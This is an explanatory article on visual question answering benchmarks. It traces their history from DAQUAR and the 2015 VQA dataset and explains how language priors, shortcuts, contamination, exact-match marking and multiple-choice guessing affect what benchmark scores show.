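# Visual question answering benchmarks as measures of AI progress

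## What visual question answering benchmarks are and what they were meant to show

A visual question answering (VQA) benchmark is a test for computer systems in which each item pairs an image with a question about it in ordinary language. A program scores the system's answers against answers that people gave. One item from the best-known of these benchmarks, the VQA dataset of 2015, pairs a photograph of a hydrant with the question "What color is the hydrant?" Three people who saw the photograph all answered "white and orange". Three others who saw only the question answered "red", "red" and "yellow".

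To answer "white and orange", a system has to work out that the question asks for the colour of the hydrant, find the hydrant in the image, recognise both colours and put them into words. Other questions require other skills. "What number is the bus?" requires reading, "How many bikes are there?" requires counting, and "Is this man crying?" requires recognising what a person is doing. Antol, Agrawal and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in *VQA*, also wanted questions that need common sense. For example, "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" is easy for anyone who looks for glasses and knows what they are for.

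### Why questions instead of captions

In 2014 and 2015, the popular task in research combining vision and language was image captioning, in which a system writes a sentence describing a photograph. The results looked impressive. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) discusses a caption about a giraffe standing on grass next to a tree. The system had trained on MS COCO, a Microsoft collection of more than 120,000 photographs with five human-written captions each. Many of its giraffe photographs are so alike that one sentence would describe them all, so the system could have written the caption without identifying every object and working out how they were arranged, though a reader would naturally assume it had done both.

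Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, tested how well a program could caption photographs using only copied captions. For each new photograph, the program found the most similar training photographs, typically 50 to 200, pooled their captions and returned the one that most resembled the rest. On the official MS COCO test, it came second or third among the published systems on most of the automatic measures. On BLEU, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with reference captions, the copied captions scored 27.9 and captions written by people scored 21.7. Human judges rated about 27% of the copied captions as at least equal to a person's, against 34% for a system that composed its own. Composing captions therefore did help, but little of the benefit showed up in the automatic scores.

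Captioning was therefore a poor test, because it was too easy to do passably and too hard to mark. Zitnick and colleagues illustrate the marking problem with nine captions for one photograph of a man and a beer bottle. The longer captions mention his two hands, his white t-shirt, his curly hair or the label on the bottle, and the writers agree only when they write something as bare as "a man holding a beer bottle".

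Asking questions about images seemed to fix both problems. A question can be about any detail, including the background, so a vague grasp of the scene should no longer be enough. The answers are also short (89% of those about photographs in the 2015 dataset are a single word), so a program can check them. Antol and colleagues made their case in terms of "AI-complete" tasks, an informal name for problems that nobody could solve without solving artificial intelligence as a whole. They said such a task should require knowledge from more than one field, such as vision and language, and should have a well-defined numerical measure so that researchers can track progress. Captioning did not meet the second condition. It also required less knowledge than people had supposed, since a coarse impression of the scene plus statistics on which words tend to follow which produced reasonable captions.

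The longer version of the same paper, *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), tested how well people answered the questions with different information. People who saw the photograph scored 83%, those who got a human-written caption instead scored 57%, on a smaller sample, and those who got only the question scored 41%. The gap between the first two scores supports the case for questions, because it shows that a caption leaves out much of what they ask about. The 41% is less encouraging, because people earned it without seeing the photograph or a caption.

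A task can meet both conditions, drawing on several fields and having a precise measure, while some systems do well on the measure by other means. A year later, Zitnick and colleagues added the missing requirement that the task must not be solvable by "shortcuts" or "cheats", and conceded that someone might still find solutions to VQA that do not need "true AI".

### Earlier attempts

Blind people were asking questions about photographs before anyone built a benchmark for the task. In 2010, *VizWiz*, by Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, described a phone application that let blind users take a picture, speak a question and hear answers from paid workers on the web. Eleven blind people tried it in daily life. They asked about a banknote's denomination, the contents of a can and the temperature an oven was set to (the workers answered 425, 400 and 450). The first answer took a little over two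 minutes on average, and each question cost about seven cents. Bigham and colleagues used human workers because they judged that automatic systems were still far from answering arbitrary questions about photographs. Antol and colleagues later named visually impaired users as one group an automatic system could serve.

*A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes* (Malinowski and Fritz, 2014) introduced DAQUAR, the first substantial dataset for machines, built on 1,449 photographs of indoor scenes. Five people wrote its 12,468 question-answer pairs. Each answer had to be a basic colour, a number, an object from a list of 894 categories, or a set of these. The paper's system turned each photograph into a list of facts about objects, colours and positions, and each question into a logical query over those facts. Even with image regions that people had labelled by hand,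 it answered 7.86% of the questions correctly, compared with 4.4% for always giving the most common answer.

Independent human annotators scored only 50.2%. This was partly because the photographs are cluttered and sometimes badly lit, as *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the early datasets, points out, and partly because people use different names for the same object, such as "night stand" and "cabinet". Malinowski and Fritz concluded in *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* (2014) that, since no single true answer exists, a benchmark of this kind should collect many answers to each question and reward agreement with them. The VQA dataset took the same approach, with ten answers per question.

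*Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a rival design that did not use ordinary language. A program asks a vision system a chain of yes/no questions, perhaps starting with whether there is a person in a certain part of a street scene. If there is, and a second person is found, the program might later ask "Are person1 and person2 talking?", an example given by Brown University (2015), where one of the designers worked. A human operator supplies the true answer to each question or rejects the question as ambiguous. Using statistics from training images, the program picks questions whose answers are close to a coin toss given all the previous answers, so a system gains almost nothing by relying on how streets usually look. Geman and colleagues wrote, "In this sense, the test is only about vision". For the VQA dataset, by contrast, people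 could ask whatever they liked in their own words, but nothing in the method kept the answers unpredictable.

### From a score to a claim about progress

Anyone who cites a rising VQA score as evidence that machines see better than they used to is relying on a chain of inferences:

1. The score is high, so the answers are correct.
2. The answers are correct, so the system used the image.
3. The system used the image, so it understands what the image shows.
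4. The scores are rising, so machines are making progress in understanding images.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mirage* that evaluations of leading models have rested on the assumption that higher accuracy on such benchmarks means greater visual understanding. Each step from benchmark score to behavior in practice needs its own evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point about AI benchmarks that even good evidence of a capability is not enough to establish what a model will do in practice.

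How well a score reflects correct answers depends on how the answers are marked. When asked for the shape of a plate, one person in the 2015 data wrote "circle" and two wrote "round", and a program that compares strings of letters treats these as different answers. Such strict marking also lowers the *human score*, which is the score people get under the same rule. The human score was 83% on the VQA dataset and 50% on DAQUAR, so a system scoring 50% would have been far behind people on VQA but level with them on DAQUAR. The *chance level* is the score a system gets by guessing at random, which is 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options. A score of 55% on yes/no questions is therefore barely better than guessing.

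The assumption that correct answers show a system used the image has caused the most trouble. Researchers divide a benchmark into a *training set*, from which a system learns, and a *test set*, on which they mark it. In DAQUAR these held 6,794 and 5,674 question-answer pairs, from different photographs. The division stops a system from reciting answers it has seen, but the same people, with the same habits, wrote the questions in both sets. So a system can learn a *language prior*, which is how likely each answer is given only the wording of the question. Bananas in photographs are mostly yellow, and a system that has learned this can usually answer "What color is the banana?" without using the image. People have such priors too. When three people had to guess what a sign said without seeing it, two correctly guessed "stop".

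The obvious check is to remove the image and record the *question-only score*, the score of a system that gets only the question and any answer options. In an experiment in *Are You Talking to a Machine?* (2015), twelve judges looked at images, questions and answers and decided whether each answer came from a person. They judged 64.7% of the full system's answers to be human. A version without the image did very badly, but some of its answers still passed as human, partly because certain questions included the possible answers in their wording. The check takes little effort and can expose serious weaknesses in a benchmark, as it soon did with the VQA dataset.

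A model can also answer from memory. *Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, for example because a web page it trained on reproduced test items with their solutions. Companies often do not disclose what their models trained on, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) describes one method, which is to alter a test item without making it harder and check whether the model still answers correctly. A model that had only memorised the original will tend to fail.

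A system that uses the image may still use very little of it. Agrawal and colleagues reported that adding the image to one simple 2015 model raised its accuracy on questions beginning "What sport" from 38% to 81% but lowered it on "How many" questions from 44% to 40%. The model was using the general look of the scene, which is enough to tell tennis from surfing but does not help with counting. Answering "tennis" from the colour of the court, without regard to what the players are doing, is a *shortcut*, a way to reach the expected answer without using the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Relying on a language prior is another. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

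The benchmark can be too narrow even when nobody cheats. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows a term from educational testing, construct underrepresentation, for a test that leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. Everyday photographs test only part of the ability to answer questions about images. A model can do well on classic VQA and still do very badly on simple chart questions, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field.

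Rising scores don't necessarily show progress. Scores can rise because researchers tune their systems to the test. Stuart Geman, one of the designers of the yes/no test, told Brown University that "we tend to 'teach to the test'". Scores can also rise because newer models train on more of the web, and so on more leaked test items. And scores can stop rising while systems go on improving. This happens at *saturation*, when the leading systems score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) regard saturation as the main reason new benchmarks keep appearing, and cite BIG-Bench Hard, a text-only reasoning test on which GPT-4o reached 90%.

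Even a clean rise in a benchmark's scores may not mean that models have improved at the ability it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed with one another as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same ability. Much of a gain on a visual benchmark might therefore come from something that has little to do with vision, such as a better command of language.

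### Three generations of systems

How easily each link breaks depends on the kind of system being tested, and there have been roughly three kinds. From 2015 to about 2019, most systems were classifiers that learned from a single dataset. The best of those in the 2015 paper turned the photograph into one list of numbers and the question into another, multiplied the two element by element, and picked an answer from the 1,000 most frequent in the data, which covered 83% of the answers people had given. Everything such a system learned about bananas came from the benchmark's training set. Then came models such as ViLBERT and LXMERT, which researchers first trained on large numbers of images paired with text and then adapted to VQA. The third kind is today's vision-language models, general-purpose systems that take images and text and produce text. Flamingo and BLIP-2 were early examples. According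 to *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), developers usually build these models by taking an existing large language model and adding an adapter that converts the image into the same kind of units the model uses for words. The models write free-form answers, and many can answer a benchmark's questions without any training on its training set, which *Hierarchical Vision-Language Reasoning for Multimodal Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) and other papers call zero-shot use. Their training on web data gives them far more language priors than any single dataset could, and that data may include the test itself.

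## How the 2015 VQA dataset was built and why models did well without the image

Agrawal and colleagues knew that people can answer some questions about a photograph without seeing it, and tried to keep such questions out of the VQA dataset (now called VQA v1). Even so, a model given only the question scored 50%, and their best model that also used the image scored only seven points higher. The gap was small partly because of how people wrote the questions and partly because of how the models learned from them.

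### Collecting the questions and answers

The dataset has two parts. The larger uses 204,721 photographs from MS COCO, which Agrawal and colleagues chose because they tend to show several objects in their usual surroundings. The other uses 50,000 clip-art scenes that paid workers assembled from 20 human figures with movable limbs and eight facial expressions, more than 100 objects and 31 animals. A program can list the pieces in each scene, so researchers can use the clip art to study reasoning without first solving object recognition.

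Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the questions. In pilot studies, workers were asked for questions that a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot" would find hard, and the robot version produced the most varied and interesting ones. The final instructions described a robot that could name and locate every object and could recognise the kind of scene, people's expressions, and the colour and texture of things. Workers were asked to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any person looking at the image could easily answer, and to ask only questions that required the image. Three workers each wrote one question per image. Later workers saw the earlier questions and were told that the robot already knew the answers, which encouraged them to ask something new. This produced 614,163 questions about photographs and 150,000 about clip-art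 scenes.

Many workers seem not to have taken the robot's supposed abilities very seriously. They were told it could recognise colours, yet 9% of the questions about photographs begin with "What color". Agrawal and colleagues also had other workers judge how old a person would need to be to answer each of 10,000 questions. These workers judged that an eight-year-old could answer 55% of them.

Ten more workers looked at the image and answered each question in "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". A model's answer gets full credit if at least three of the ten gave the same one. Another three workers answered without seeing the image. Their guesses showed how well people could answer using common sense alone. They also supplied plausible wrong options for a multiple-choice version of the test, which has 18 options per question.

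To guard against systems tuned to the test, Agrawal and colleagues split the test photographs into four portions. They allowed unlimited submissions on only one portion and kept the results on another secret, so that a large gap between portions would raise suspicion. These precautions don't stop a model from relying on language priors, which are the same in every portion.

### The baseline model

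The best model in the 2015 paper processed the photograph and the question separately and combined them late:

1. VGGNet, a neural network that had already learned to sort photographs into object categories, processes the photograph. The model takes the 4,096 numbers in VGGNet's last hidden layer and rescales them so that the list has length one.
2. A recurrent network, which takes in the words of the question one at a time and updates an internal memory after each, turns the question into a list of 2,048 numbers.
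3. Two further layers convert both lists to 1,024 numbers each. The model then multiplies them element by element, the first number by the first, the second by the second, and so on.
4. A small network turns the result into a probability for each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data, and the model outputs the most probable one.

Training left VGGNet fixed and adjusted the rest of the model to raise the probability of the answers people had given. This objective did not depend on how the model reached an answer, so learning that the answer to "How many" questions is usually "2" helped as much as learning to count. Counting was also hard for this model because it had only one list of numbers to describe the whole photograph and could not focus on a particular part of it.

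### Scores with and without the image

Agrawal and colleagues compared this model with versions that lacked the image or the question, and with simple rules that involve no understanding. The table gives percentages for free-form answers to questions about the photographs. "Other" covers questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

| Who answers, and from what | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
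|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Model, image only | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Most common answer for the question's first words | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Model, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Model, question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People, question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

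Seeing the image raised people's score by 42 points and the model's by seven. On number questions, people gained 58 points and the model gained two. For number questions, a rule that gave the most common answer for the question's first words scored within a point of the full model.

Without the image, people did worse than the question-only model, and on yes/no questions they did slightly worse than always answering "yes". They got only about 21% on "other" questions, and Agrawal and colleagues concluded from this that visual information is critical to the task. That is true for people, but the question-only model got 30% on the same kind of question because it had learned from nearly 370,000 questions by the same pool of writers, while the people had only everyday knowledge to guess from.

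Agrawal and colleagues also estimated that their best model "performs as well as a 4.74 year old child". They took the age that workers thought each question required, weighted it by the model's score on that question, and averaged the results. A perfect model would get an age of 8.98, the average for all the questions, and a model that is right about half the time would get about half that. By the same arithmetic, the question-only model, which never received an image, would get an age of a little over four.

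The seven-point gain is also limited as evidence, because it measures how much the image added to the score, not how often the model used the image. A model might work out from the photograph that a banana is yellow, while the question-only model gets the same credit by guessing. To find out what the full model was doing, researchers had to run further tests on it with the image in place, as several groups did in 2016.

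### Where the image helped

With questions grouped by their first words, the image raised scores a great deal for a few groups and not at all for many others. These figures, in percent, are for a simpler version of the model that records which words a question contains but mostly ignores their order.

| First words | Share of questions | Question only | Question and image | People with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
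| is the | 10.16 | 70.76 | 69.87 | 95.67 |
| how many | 10.28 | 43.78 | 40.33 | 86.32 |
| are | 7.57 | 73.96 | 73.58 | 95.24 |
| is there | 3.60 | 86.50 | 86.37 | 96.43 |
| what is | 13.84 | 23.57 | 34.28 | 73.68 |
| what color | 8.98 | 33.37 | 43.53 | 86.06 |
| what animal | 0.53 | 23.12 | 59.70 | 92.51 |
| what sport | 0.81 | 37.96 | 81.12 | 95.59 |

About 45% of the questions in the dataset are of kinds for which the image added less than half a point or lowered the score. These include five openings that are not in the table, such as "is this" and "why". The image helped most on sport and animal questions, which make up little more than 1% of the dataset. Most of the overall gain came from common questions with modest improvements. Questions beginning "what is" contributed roughly one and a half points to the total, about four times as much as the sport questions.

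The sports result is still evidence that the model used the image, even if only the general look of the scene. The animal questions also suited the model, because VGGNet had learned to recognise things such as an animal that fills the frame.

### Why the wording gave so much away

Some answers were far more common than others. Goyal, Khot and colleagues reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". (Agrawal and colleagues put "2" at 26%, but they were counting individual people's answers to all number questions.) According to the survey *Visual Question Answering*, the dataset contains the question "What color are the trees?" 73 times, and the majority answer is green in 70 of them. This skew comes partly from the world, where most trees are green, and partly from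 the collection of images. For example, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues found in *Yin and Yang* (2015) that "Is it raining?" always had the answer "no" in the clip-art scenes, because the clip-art library contained no rain.

The question writers could also see the image, so they tended to ask about things that were in it. They mostly asked whether there was a clock tower when there was one, and Agrawal, Batra and Parikh note that people asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow did. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (Kafle and Kanan, 2017) reports that the answer to 79% of "Is there a" questions was "yes". For some questions, the likely answer is "no" instead. Zhang and colleagues found 22 clip-art questions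 that began "Are there leaves on", and always answering "no" scored 98% on them, because people rarely ask about the leaves on a tree unless it is bare.

Telling workers to ask only questions that require the image could not have prevented this pattern. "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" follows that instruction, because nobody can be sure of the answer without seeing the image. The pattern appears only across thousands of questions, so no single worker could have noticed it.

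The answers in the test set were also skewed in the same way as those in the training set. "Tennis" was the most common answer to "What sport" in both, so a model that memorised it in training could score by repeating it in the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) rearranged the data so that the common answers differed between training and test, and a question-only model fell from 48% to 20%. *Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2015) reported similar evidence from DAQUAR, a 2014 dataset of indoor scenes. A network trained on the questions alone scored 17.15%, while people who guessed without the images scored less than 8%. Adding the images raised the network's score only to 19.43%.

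In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (2016), Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten measured how much of this knowledge is particular to one dataset. They used a small classifier that takes an image, a question and one possible answer, and estimates whether the three belong together. They tested it on Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset that also uses COCO photographs and offers four options per question. A version without the image scored 58.5% when trained on Visual7W and 41.1% when trained on the VQA dataset, so what it learned from one group's questions was only partly useful for answering another group's.

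Finally, models had few answers to choose from. The ten most common answers cover 51% of all answers in the VQA dataset, compared with 25% in DAQUAR and 17% in Visual7W. The baseline model could give only 1,000 different answers, and the wording of a question reduces that number further, since "What color" leaves little more than a dozen plausible ones. When Agrawal and colleagues varied the number of possible answers, the model scored 56.93% with 500 and 58.15% with 2,000, so rare answers hardly affected the result. Multiple-choice questions don't remove the problem, because the options themselves can hint at the correct answer. When Jabri and colleagues gave their classifier only the four options in Visual7W, with neither the image nor the question, it scored 52.9%, more than twice the chance level.

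### The same point in terms of probability

Goyal and colleagues put the problem formally. Let *P(A)* be the distribution of answers over the whole dataset, and *P(A | Q)* the distribution of answers given a particular question. A measure called entropy expresses how uncertain an answer is. For a question *q*, it is

*H(A | Q = q)* = −Σ *P(a | q)* log₂ *P(a | q)*

where the sum runs over all possible answers *a*. The result is in bits. A yes/no question whose answers split evenly has an entropy of one bit, and a question that always has the same answer has an entropy of zero.

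Goyal and colleagues reported that 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes", an entropy of about 0.14 bits, and that 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing" had the answer "no", an entropy of about 0.89 bits. An image can't add more information about the answer than the question leaves uncertain, so on the clock questions, a system that uses the image perfectly can score only slightly better than one that always answers "yes".

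Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset doesn't stop a model from doing well without the image. Suppose half the questions are about clocks and the answer is "yes" 98% of the time, while the other half are about something else and the answer is "no" 98% of the time. *P(A)* is then perfectly even, but a system can still score 98% without the image by answering "yes" to every clock question and "no" to the rest. If answers are marked simply right or wrong, the best possible question-only score is the probability of the most likely answer to each question, averaged over all questions. To lower it, dataset builders have to make the answers to each question less predictable. Goyal and colleagues did this for the photographs by pairing questions with a second, similar image that has a different answer, creating VQA v2.

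Even a model that never trained on the benchmark can have little uncertainty about the answer when given only the question. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58–64% on three video benchmarks without visual input. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) attributes such guessing to the wording of questions combined with what models memorised before testing.

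### How the models behaved when they had the image

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) examined three models on the dataset's validation set. One was the 2015 baseline, which scored 54%. The other two used attention, which weights regions of the image according to the question. One of these scored 57% and was the top entry on the public leaderboard in early June 2016. The other, MCB, scored 60% and won that year's VQA Challenge, the annual competition on the dataset.

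They first fed the models only part of each question. After half the words, the baseline already gave its final answer for 40% of the questions, and the two attention models did so for 49% and 45%. At that point the baseline had reached about two thirds of its accuracy on full questions. For "How many different directions are the benches facing?", it settled on "2" after the words "How many", while most people had answered "3". Early answers were sometimes correct, as with "What type of surface is the man standing on?", where the baseline settled on "grass" at the word "surface".

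In the second test the question stayed the same and the image changed. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh found 263 questions that people had asked about at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, the baseline gave the same answer for at least half of the images. The attention models did this for 42% and 40% of the questions, which suggests that they made more use of the image. A repeated answer can be right, since the sky, for example, is blue in most photographs. MCB scored 73% on questions for which it gave the same answer for just over half of the images, compared with 60% overall.

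The third test checked whether the models failed on questions unlike those in their training data. The baseline and the weaker attention model did, and the distance between a test item and its nearest training examples alone predicted about two thirds of their mistakes. For example, the baseline gave the wrong answer for a photograph of green traffic cones. It had trained on the same question about cones, but always with the answer "orange", even though both "cone" and "green" appeared in its training data. MCB's accuracy was only weakly related to distance, but it too did worse when the right answer was unlike the answers to similar training questions.

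Agrawal, Batra and Parikh called the models "myopic" and "stubborn" and said they "jump to conclusions", but warned readers not to take these words literally. They wrote that the behaviour was in some sense "correct" given the data and the training objective, which rewarded matching the dataset's statistics.

*Visual Question Answering* describes two further experiments on a version of MCB that combined several networks. In the first, Kafle and Kanan, who wrote the survey, used COCO's labels to find images with and without people, then asked the system 115,542 questions such as "Is there a person in the picture?" Half had the answer "yes" and half "no". The system scored 47%, slightly below chance, though it had scored 83% on the yes/no questions in the VQA dataset. In the second, they asked about the sport in a photograph in three ways. The system got 33.6% right for "What are they doing?",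 78% for "What are they playing?" and 86.4% for "What sport are they playing?". Some drop is reasonable because "doing" allows more kinds of answer than "playing", but a person who could see the photographs would be unlikely to get two thirds of the "doing" questions wrong.

### Simple models that matched complicated ones

If much of the score came from the questions' wording, better image processing would have little effect on it, and a simple model might do as well as an elaborate one. In *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2015) built a model that ignores word order, combines word features with image features, and chooses an answer in a single step. They reported that it takes at most ten lines of code in a standard toolkit. It scored 55.72% on the free-form test, the same as a much more complex system that drew on outside knowledge. Only one of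 the published systems they compared it with did better, by 1.5 points.

The model adds up contributions from the words and the image, so it is easy to see how much each contributed to an answer. For one photograph of a baseball game and the question "What are they doing?", the words alone favoured "playing wii", with a score of 10.62. "Playing baseball" got 8.66 from the words and 2.01 from the image, and its total of 10.67 was just enough to win. The image decided the answer, but over four fifths of the winning score came from the words.

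Jabri and colleagues found much the same with their classifier. Given the image, the question and the answer option, it scored 67.1% on Visual7W, compared with 62.2% for a version of MCB and 96% for people. But the image often added little. The classifier scored 56% with the image and 55% without it on counting, about 57% and 52% on colours, and 68% and 64% on questions beginning "Why". The image helped more on questions about what someone is doing, where the scores were 77% and 63%. They suggested that simple models might do so well because the best models are those that "cheat" the best, or because all the models of the time were so unsuited to the task that they hit about the same ceiling. The second explanation would reflect less badly on the benchmark, and their results could not rule it out.

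Comparisons were also harder because questions that begin with "Is" and "Are" are common, while those that begin with "Why" and "Where" are rare. By the survey's calculation, a system that improved by 15 points on "Is" and "Are" questions would gain about 5 points overall, whereas one that learned to answer every "Why" and "Where" question correctly would gain 4.1. Research groups that wanted a higher place on the leaderboard therefore had good reason to work on the easy questions.

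### Training on balanced scenes

These studies leave open whether the models were unable to use images properly or whether the data gave them no reason to. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the clip-art scenes, which people could edit in ways that photographs did not then allow. They asked workers to change each scene as little as possible to flip the answer to a yes/no question. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. This produced 15,623 new scenes, but for about 15% of the items in the balanced test set, the most common answer from ten people was not the one the worker had intended.

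On the original scenes, a model given only the question scored 78.90%, and one also given a general description of the scene scored 78.49%. When both models were trained and tested on the balanced scenes instead, the question-only model fell to 63.33%, slightly below the 63.85% for always answering "no". (These figures are above 50% because the scoring rule gives partial credit when people disagree.) The model with the scene description scored 71.03%, and a third model, which Zhang and colleagues designed to pick out the objects named in the question, scored 74.65%.

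A stricter test used only the pairs of scenes with opposite answers, and gave a model credit only if it answered the question correctly for both scenes. A question-only model scores zero because it always gives the same answer to both. The model that picks out objects got 9.84% of the pairs right after training on the original scenes and 34.73% after training on the balanced ones. Its design didn't change, so most of its earlier failure to use the scene came from the data. Guessing each answer by coin toss would get 25% of the pairs right, and the model with the general scene description got only 23.13% even after balanced training. Balanced data made the models use the image, but in 2015 they still could not reliably tell a scene from a slightly altered copy.

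## How answers are marked

Agrawal and colleagues reported 57.75% for their best model and 83.30% for people. Both scores depend on the rule that turns ten people's answers into a mark, and a stricter or looser rule would have changed the gap between them. Many later benchmarks use other methods, such as giving the model a list of options or having a language model decide whether an answer is right. Each method leads to different marking errors, so the same model can get very different scores on the same questions.

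### VQA accuracy

VQA accuracy, the marking rule of VQA v1 and v2, gives an answer *a* this much credit:

accuracy(*a*) = min(number of people who gave *a* / 3, 1)

Before comparing answers, a program puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. It then counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly.

The program applies the formula ten times, leaving out a different one of the ten people each time, and averages the results. Suppose two of the ten wrote "beige" and the model gives the same answer. In eight of the ten rounds, the program leaves out someone who wrote something else, so both "beige" answers remain and the model scores 2/3. In the other two rounds, only one remains and the model scores 1/3. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6.

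Agrawal and colleagues average in this way to keep machine scores consistent with human ones. A person's answer can only be compared with the other nine, since it can't count as support for itself. A person who gives a rare answer therefore scores lower than a model that gives the same one.

| People out of ten who gave the answer | Credit for a model that gives it | Credit for each of those people |
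|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

The rule allows for reasonable disagreement. If four people call a wall "white" and four call it "tan", either answer gets full credit. But the rule also gives full credit to both answers when one must be wrong, such as when people split six to four on a yes/no question. An answer that only one careless worker typed still scores 0.3.

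Agrawal and colleagues decided against measures softer than exact matching. Word2Vec, which measures how similarly people use two words, often groups together words that a marker has to distinguish, such as "left" and "right". On one-word answers, measures such as BLEU amount to exact matching anyway.

### Why people score only 83%

People scored 95.77% on yes/no questions, where there is only one way to write each answer, but 72.67% on "other" questions, where there are many. The ten people gave an average of 2.70 different answers to each question about a photograph, and exact matching counts "happy" and "joyful" as different answers, as it does a singular and its plural. People scored lowest where they had the most freedom in what to write, with 43.56% on questions beginning "Where" and 21.50% on those beginning "Why". A simple model without the image got 16.24% on the "Why" questions,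 only about five points less than people who could see the photograph. This small gap reflects the marking more than how well people understand photographs.

Suppose ten people correctly describe the shape of a plate, five writing "round", three "circle" and two "circular". The first five earn full credit, the next three earn 0.67 each and the last two 0.33 each, so the human score is 77%. A model that answers "round" scores 100%. A model that beats the human score may therefore just be better at predicting the most common wording.

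Early systems chose from the most common answers in the training set, so their wording usually matched the reference answers. Models that write their own answers lose more marks over wording. In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) had five people judge each of about 22,100 answers from four models. In 16.33% of cases, at least four of the five accepted an answer that had scored 0.3 or 0 on VQA accuracy. In 1.72%, people rejected an answer that had received credit.

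They then sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by cause, allowing more than one cause for each:

- In 34%, several different answers were right. "What are the sticks for?", about a photograph of a skier, could be "balance" or "pushing".
- In 28%, the model gave more or less detail than the reference, such as "on the right" for "right".
- In 21%, it used a synonym, such as "no entry" for "do not enter".
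- In 18%, the question was too vague or the answer too general, such as "many" for the number of sheep.

In another 8%, the five people had made the mistake.

The effect of exact matching on scores depends on the benchmark. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a model to re-mark answers from four open-weight models that exact matching had marked wrong. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, the judge accepted 28–48% of these answers, enough to raise the models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On the machine-written questions in ChartQA, a benchmark about charts, it accepted at most 4%. Re-marking hardly changed the models' ranking: one pair of neighbouring models swapped places on two of the four benchmarks, and the order stayed the same on the other two. Exact matching therefore ranked these models more reliably than it measured their accuracy.

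### Multiple choice

With a list of options, the program only has to check which one the model picked, so wording no longer matters. In the multiple-choice version of VQA v1, the 18 options include the most common of the ten people's answers, the guesses of the three people who had not seen the image, and the ten most popular answers in the whole dataset, such as "yes", "2" and "white". Random answers to other questions fill the remaining places. The guesses are meant to stop a model from finding the right option by common sense alone. The popular answers hide the type of question, since a model could otherwise recognize a yes/no question by the presence of "yes" and "no" among the options. The options still made the test easier. The best model's accuracy rose from 57.75% without options to 62.70% with them, and the accuracy of the version without the image rose by about as much, from 50.39%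 to 55.88%.

Most later benchmarks offer far fewer options, which raises the chance level, 1/*N* for *N* options. Guessing distorts results further when researchers pool several models or attempts. If *M* guessers each pick one of *N* options at random, the probability that at least one of them is right is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*M*

If models guess at random and independently on a question with four options, the chance that at least one answers correctly is 25% for one model, 76% for five and 99.96% for 27. A correct answer from at least one model in a large group is therefore very weak evidence that any model can solve the question.

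Models can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and they favour some positions in the list of options over others. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 3,217 questions with two to four options each, introduced circular evaluation to correct for both problems. The program asks a question with *N* options *N* times, shifting the options by one place each time, and credits the model only if it is right every time. In the paper's example, a model counts the apples in a picture and chooses from 4, 3, 2 and 1. It picks the right number in three of the four rounds, so it gets no credit. A model that always answers "A" would score 25% on four-option questions with evenly spread answers if each were asked once, but zero under circular evaluation. The method tests only four of the 24 possible orders of four options, which takes fewer model runs than testing them all.

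All the models that Liu and colleagues tested lost points under circular evaluation. GPT-4v, OpenAI's leading model for images at the time, fell by 10.8 points to 74.3%. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, so luck and habit accounted for almost all of its original score. The method also separated models more clearly, widening the gap between the two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5 from 2.1 points to 4.7.

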